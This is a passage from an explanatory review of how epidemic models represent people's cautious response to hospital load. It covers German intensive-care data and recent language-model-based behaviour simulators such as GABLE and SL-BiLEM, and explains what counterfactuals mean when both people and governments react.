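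Here Rₘ is the value R would have under the current rules if hospitals were empty. When admissions reach 100 a day, people's caution halves transmission.

Suppose there are 1,000 infections a day and 2% of infected people go to hospital ten days after infection, so hospitals admit 20 people a day. Suppose also that a generation of infections lasts five days and that immunity has no effect. With Rₘ at 1.2, R is 1.2/1.2 = 1 and infections stay level. The government then lifts a rule that blocks 25% of transmission, which raises Rₘ to 1.6.

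| What happens after the rule ends | Infections a day after 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stays in force | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nobody reacts | 5,620 | 31,570 |
| People react to admissions | 3,840 | 2,660 |
| People react, and the government restores the rule once admissions pass 50 a day | 3,840 | 840 |

If people react but the government does not, infections peak after about five weeks and eventually settle at 3,000 a day. Hospitals then admit 60 people a day, and R is 1.6/1.6 = 1 again. Infections overshoot 3,000 a day at first because admissions reflect infections from ten days earlier.

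The rule blocks 25% of transmission in every row. But on day 60, the last row has fewer infections than if the rule had never ended, because the government has restored the rule while people are still being careful. Someone who compared only those two figures would conclude that lifting the rule had helped.

Pant and colleagues fitted three versions of their feedback model and a model with constant transmission to deaths in 19 American states and Washington, DC, from March to July 2020. Each feedback version fitted better than the constant model in at least 18 of the 20 places. Compared with one of the feedback versions, the constant model underestimated R0 by a median of 1.26 and overestimated the share of people eventually infected by about three percentage points. Because a single rate must fit both the steep rise in deaths and the later decline, the fitted rate is too low for the start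 and too high for the end.

These models have no separate term for government rules, however, so they include the effect of a stay-at-home order in people's response to deaths and can't be used to simulate lifting the order alone. Attributing all changes in behaviour to the rules would be the opposite mistake. *A realistic agent-based simulation model for COVID-19 based on a traffic simulation* (Müller, Balmer and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in German mobility data, most of the change in behaviour in the spring of 2020 came before the national contact ban took effect.

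### Separating caution from rules in Germany

Schulte, Leithäuser and Mohring include both in *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics*. They fitted a compartmental model to detected cases and intensive-care patients in Hesse, Lower Saxony, Rhineland-Palatinate and Thuringia from February to December 2021. The transmission rate is a product of four factors:

β(t) = β₀ × season(t) × rules(t) × caution(t)

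The factor for rules can change only on dates when the state changed its regulations. The factor for caution depends on r, the reported number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care per 100,000 people:

caution = 1 − η / (1 + exp(−δ(r − ζ)))

Here η is the largest possible reduction, ζ is the occupancy at which the reduction is half of η, and δ determines how suddenly people react. With the values for Rhineland-Palatinate, caution cuts transmission by 13% at the year's lowest occupancy (0.29 patients per 100,000), by 34% at 0.95 and by 61% at 2.

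Cases and intensive-care data alone can't show why transmission fell, so the team let the rules factor change from one period to the next but kept the caution curve the same all year. If intensive-care occupancy rises and transmission falls while the rules stay the same, the model attributes the fall to caution. If the same occupancy occurs under two sets of rules, the model attributes any difference in transmission to the rules.

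This works only if both assumptions hold. For instance, people who gradually tire of an unchanged rule would distort the estimate of caution. Governments also tend to tighten rules as intensive care fills up, which moves both factors together. The team acknowledges that the data generally determine only the product of the two factors well, and it had to search for good starting values before the fit could separate them.

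At each state's peak occupancy, caution cut transmission by between 68% (Rhineland-Palatinate) and 82% (Thuringia), on top of the effect of the rules. For most of the year, the rules had the larger effect.

The team then ran two counterfactuals for each state. The first kept the real rules but removed people's caution, and infections rose to orders of magnitude above the recorded level. The same happened in the second, which removed the rules but let caution respond to the simulated number of patients. Even the greatest caution seen in 2021 could not stop the Alpha wave, except partly in Hesse. The team concludes that Germany needed both the rules and people's caution.

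Schulte and colleagues warn against taking the numbers literally. In the run without caution, governments impose each rule on the same date and at the same strength as they did in reality, "despite totally different dynamics". They call that scenario "purely academic", because a real government would have tightened its rules long before infections rose so far. In the run without rules, people react to occupancy, but the caution curve is extended to levels that no state reached. The data also included no period with full intensive-care wards and no rules, so nobody knows whether people would have reacted in the same way.

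The run without rules is also weak because it depends directly on β₀, which the team could not estimate from the data. They set it at 2.788 infections per day, a rough figure based on contact surveys from before the pandemic. Over the model's five-day infectious period, that makes R0 about 13.9, before isolation of detected cases. Imperial's estimate for Europe was 3.8, and even a variant that spread 50% faster would have an R0 of only 5.7. Ignoring season, immunity and isolation, the greatest observed caution would lower R from 13.9 to between 2.5 and 4.5, or from 5.7 to between 1.0 and 1.8. With the lower R0, caution alone might have nearly controlled the epidemic in Thuringia and Hesse, and the simulated waves would have been far smaller everywhere. The run without caution doesn't have this problem, since it keeps the fitted product of β₀ and the rules.

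The fitted seasonal effect is also very large. Transmission at the summer low is 73% to 92% below the winter peak, depending on the state, whereas the Warwick model of England used 10% by default and 40% as an alternative. If the true seasonal effect was smaller, behaviour must have changed less between summer and the spring and autumn periods when hospital wards were crowded, and the combined effect of rules and caution was smaller too.

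### A language model in place of a response curve

Schulte and colleagues chose the shape of the caution curve in advance. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, replace such a curve with a language model. Their system, called GABLE, simulates France in weekly steps:

1. The language model receives the age of one person and that person's contact diary from a French survey carried out before the pandemic. It also receives a plain-language list of the current rules, how long they have been in force, and the latest epidemic figures. It returns the contacts that would still take place.
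2. The program repeats this for 650 diaries. It removes school contacts during holidays, makes sure that people still meet some of their household, and combines the answers into a contact matrix for four age groups.
3. An epidemic model uses the matrix to simulate infections and hospital admissions for a week.
4. The projected admissions go into the next week's prompt.

The language model receives no news reports, so its information about the epidemic comes from the counts and the list of rules. The researchers also put a good deal of behavioural theory in the prompt, including that a severe epidemic pushes people to give up contacts, that people tire of long restrictions and that compliance is never perfect. The researchers therefore largely determine the direction of the response, and the language model mainly determines its size.

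It also can only keep or delete contacts already in the diary, so it can't represent a child spending the day with grandparents when school closes, or friends meeting at home because they can't meet in a bar. These substitutions matter when a government lifts or imposes a single rule.

Mao and colleagues tried three small language models. The survey participants averaged 12.67 contacts a day before the pandemic. For the first lockdown, the language models produced between 3.15 and 3.74, close to the 3.44 in contact matrices that another team had built from mobility data. Mao and colleagues did not check the generated contacts directly against repeated measurements of real contacts during the pandemic.

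The epidemic model also multiplies all contacts by a correction factor, chosen so that the simulation matches recorded admissions. A factor of 1 means no correction. The median factor was 1.13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.20 for the mobility data and 1.59 for GPT-4o mini. To limit the number of queries, Mao and colleagues used only GPT-4o mini for their forecasts and counterfactuals, although it had required the largest correction.

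### Forecasts and the policy-conditioned check

The team made four-week forecasts of hospital admissions in each of 13 consecutive weeks, starting on 14 September 2020. The forecasts cover the autumn wave and France's second lockdown. GABLE had no information about future rule changes, so each forecast was based on the current rules continuing.

Its average weighted interval score, where lower is better, was 1,298. The same epidemic model with mobility data scored 2,443, and three statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148. For one-week forecasts, it was no better than the best statistical method. Its 95% intervals contained 96% of outcomes, while the other methods' intervals contained 71% to 83%. The largest errors came from forecasts made just before the lockdown.

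These are good results, but they don't show that the language model produced them. The mobility version kept contacts at their latest level for all four weeks, while GABLE could lower them as its own projected admissions rose. Any form of feedback might have helped. *Unraveling the role of adapting risk perception during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) reproduces key trends in mobility in several European countries with a very simple behaviour model. A fair test would have compared GABLE with the same epidemic model using a one-line formula such as the one for R above. The 13 forecasts also overlap and cover a single wave.

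For the policy-conditioned check, the team repeated the forecasts with the rules that France actually adopted. The average error grew from 2.8% at one week to 21.7% at four weeks. By the fourth week, projected admissions were on average 12% too low, so GABLE tended to overestimate how much the rules reduced admissions.

The check is more informative than Google's, in which the real policies and the real mobility data went into the model together. Here only the description of the rules changed, as it does in a counterfactual. Mao and colleagues' figures for two dates show how much this helped:

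| Forecast from | Error in total admissions over four weeks, real rules | Error if the old rules had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October, before the lockdown | −10% | about +32% |
| 23 November, before the easing | −3% | about −12% |

(The last column combines the reported error with the reported difference between the two projections.)

On both dates, the model's forecast was more accurate with the real rules. This is evidence that the model responds to a package of measures in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. The evidence is weaker for the easing, because the nine-point improvement is small compared with the model's usual error at four weeks. The team also chose these two dates because they had the largest simulated effects from changing the rules.

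### The counterfactual projections

France eased its restrictions in two stages, relaxing workplace rules at the end of November and limits on movement in mid-December. In GABLE, keeping the old rules would have reduced contacts by 10.8% and admissions by 9.6% over four weeks. Delaying both stages by a week would have reduced admissions by 5.3%.

Closing all schools during the easing, with the other rules unchanged, reduced contacts by 15.9% and admissions by 11.4%. Contacts fell by 45% among adolescents but by only 2% among people over 65. The delayed easing and the school closure have the same average score on the Oxford stringency index, a common measure of how strict a country's rules are, so a model that used only the index could not have told them apart.

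No test supports the estimate for schools specifically. The large cut for adolescents follows mostly from how many school contacts the diaries contain, and the epidemic model assigns the same risk to a contact in a classroom as to one in a bar. The small cut for older people depends on the rule that nobody makes new contacts. The result therefore depends on a contact survey and a few assumptions, as it did in Victoria.

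### Could the language model already know what happened?

GPT-4o mini's training text must include many accounts of the pandemic. If the model identified the setting as France in November 2020, its answers could have drawn on information about how people went on to behave, which no forecaster had at the time. Mao and colleagues therefore left out the dates and called the disease "a febrile respiratory infectious disease". But the prompt still named France and gave exact figures, such as 303,116 new cases in a week.

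They then repeated the forecasts with more and with less information:

| Prompt | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|
| No country, and words such as "high" or "rising" instead of numbers | 1,380 |
| Standard prompt | 1,298 |
| COVID-19, France and the exact week named | 1,241 |

Contacts also changed little, and their correlations with the standard version were 0.92 and 0.95. The team concludes that the results don't depend much on clues to the historical episode, but acknowledges that this can't rule out an influence from training.

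The differences may be small because GPT-4o mini did not use what it had learned about the pandemic in training, or because it recognised the pandemic in all three versions. Lockdowns, curfews and 33 weeks of restrictions are strong clues even without a country or a date.

Masking also cannot remove what the language model learned about lockdowns in general. It may have learned from accounts of 2020 that people keep seeing their families and tire of rules. That knowledge would be useful in a future pandemic, but it would make a test on 2020 too easy, because the training text describes the behaviour the model has to predict. Only forecasts of a new epidemic, published in advance, would settle how well the method works.

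### SL-BiLEM and epidemic world models

In *SL-BiLEM*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) give language models a smaller role. A language model turns policy documents into dates and strictness scores between 0 and 1. The rest is an SEIR model whose transmission rate is the product of a baseline and factors for policy, media coverage and compliance. A small neural network calculates compliance from recent cases and the strictness of the rules. The researchers constrain the network so that compliance never falls when risk rises, and they limit how much compliance can change in a day.

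The forecasts were tested on three real outbreaks: COVID-19 on the Diamond Princess cruise ship in 2020, influenza at a British boarding school in 1978, and COVID-19 in an Illinois school district in 2022. SL-BiLEM had the lowest error on the ship and at the boarding school. In Illinois, a much simpler model in which transmission drops once cases pass a threshold did slightly better.

These outbreaks provide little evidence about lifting restrictions. The ship's quarantine began on the first day of the data, and the boarding school had no formal restrictions, so only the Illinois data could include a change of policy. Wang and colleagues tested their estimates of policy effects on simulated epidemics, where they knew the true effects. The error was at most 15% of the true effect in all 27 experiments. An agent-based model generated those epidemics, which makes the test harder than Google's,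 where the simulator and the forecasting model used the same equations.

It is unclear whether feedback continues in SL-BiLEM's counterfactuals. The published procedure recalculates the policy factor but leaves the compliance factor unchanged. If the program follows it literally, people in the counterfactual are as careful as they were in reality, however many cases there are. Its results would then belong in the "nobody reacts" row of the first table.

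*Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general framework. In robotics and game-playing, a world model is a learned simulator that an AI system uses to try out actions before taking them. For an epidemic, the hidden state would include true infections, immunity, contacts and behaviour, and the actions would be policies. The framework also lets policies affect the data, since ending a testing programme, for example, can lower reported cases while infections rise.

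As a demonstration, the team trained a language model on real data from all 50 American states to predict the trend in hospital admissions a week ahead. Other language models then proposed policies for six weeks from September 2022. In the simulation, GPT-4o mini's proposals reduced admissions by 46.5%, compared with 37.1% under the states' actual policies. There is no evidence that its proposals would have worked in reality. The system that selects policies can also exploit errors in the simulator, so a larger simulated benefit may only reflect a larger error. Memon and colleagues list better tests of counterfactuals as future work.

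| Model | What real data tested | What only simulations support |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Forecasts, and projections under the rules France adopted | Effects of alternative rules |
| Wang and colleagues | Forecasts of three outbreaks | Accuracy of estimated policy effects |
| Memon and colleagues | How often proposed policies matched real ones | Effects of the proposed policies on admissions |

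### What "holding the rest fixed" means with feedback

Once people and governments react, "remove one measure and hold the rest fixed" can mean at least three things. The modeller can fix what people do, fix how they respond to the epidemic, or fix how both people and the government respond. In the worked example, these choices give 31,570, 2,660 and 840 infections a day after 60 days, respectively. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) similarly argues that the net effect of a policy depends on how it interacts with people's existing response to risk.

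An official deciding how many hospital beds to prepare needs the run in which both people and the government react. The run in which only people react is more useful for deciding whether to keep the rule, because the other run includes the government's later decision to restore it. But the number of infections doesn't measure what people give up to avoid infection. When infections settle at 3,000 a day, people's own caution blocks exactly as much extra transmission as the rule did. They are giving up about as much as they did under the rule, though they can now choose what to give up, and there are three times as many infections.

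This also makes the effect of a rule easy to miss in data. R is 1 before the rule ends and 1 again some months later. A single fitted number for all precautionary behaviour, such as Warwick's for England, would also return to its old value, so an analyst who looked only at these two quantities would conclude that the rule had no effect.

Even a model in which people respond to the number of hospital patients in a fixed way makes an assumption, because lifting a rule may change that response. It may reassure people, or make them more careful because the government no longer protects them. To measure this effect, researchers would need data from places with similar numbers of hospital patients but very different rules, and the German data for 2021 did not include such places.
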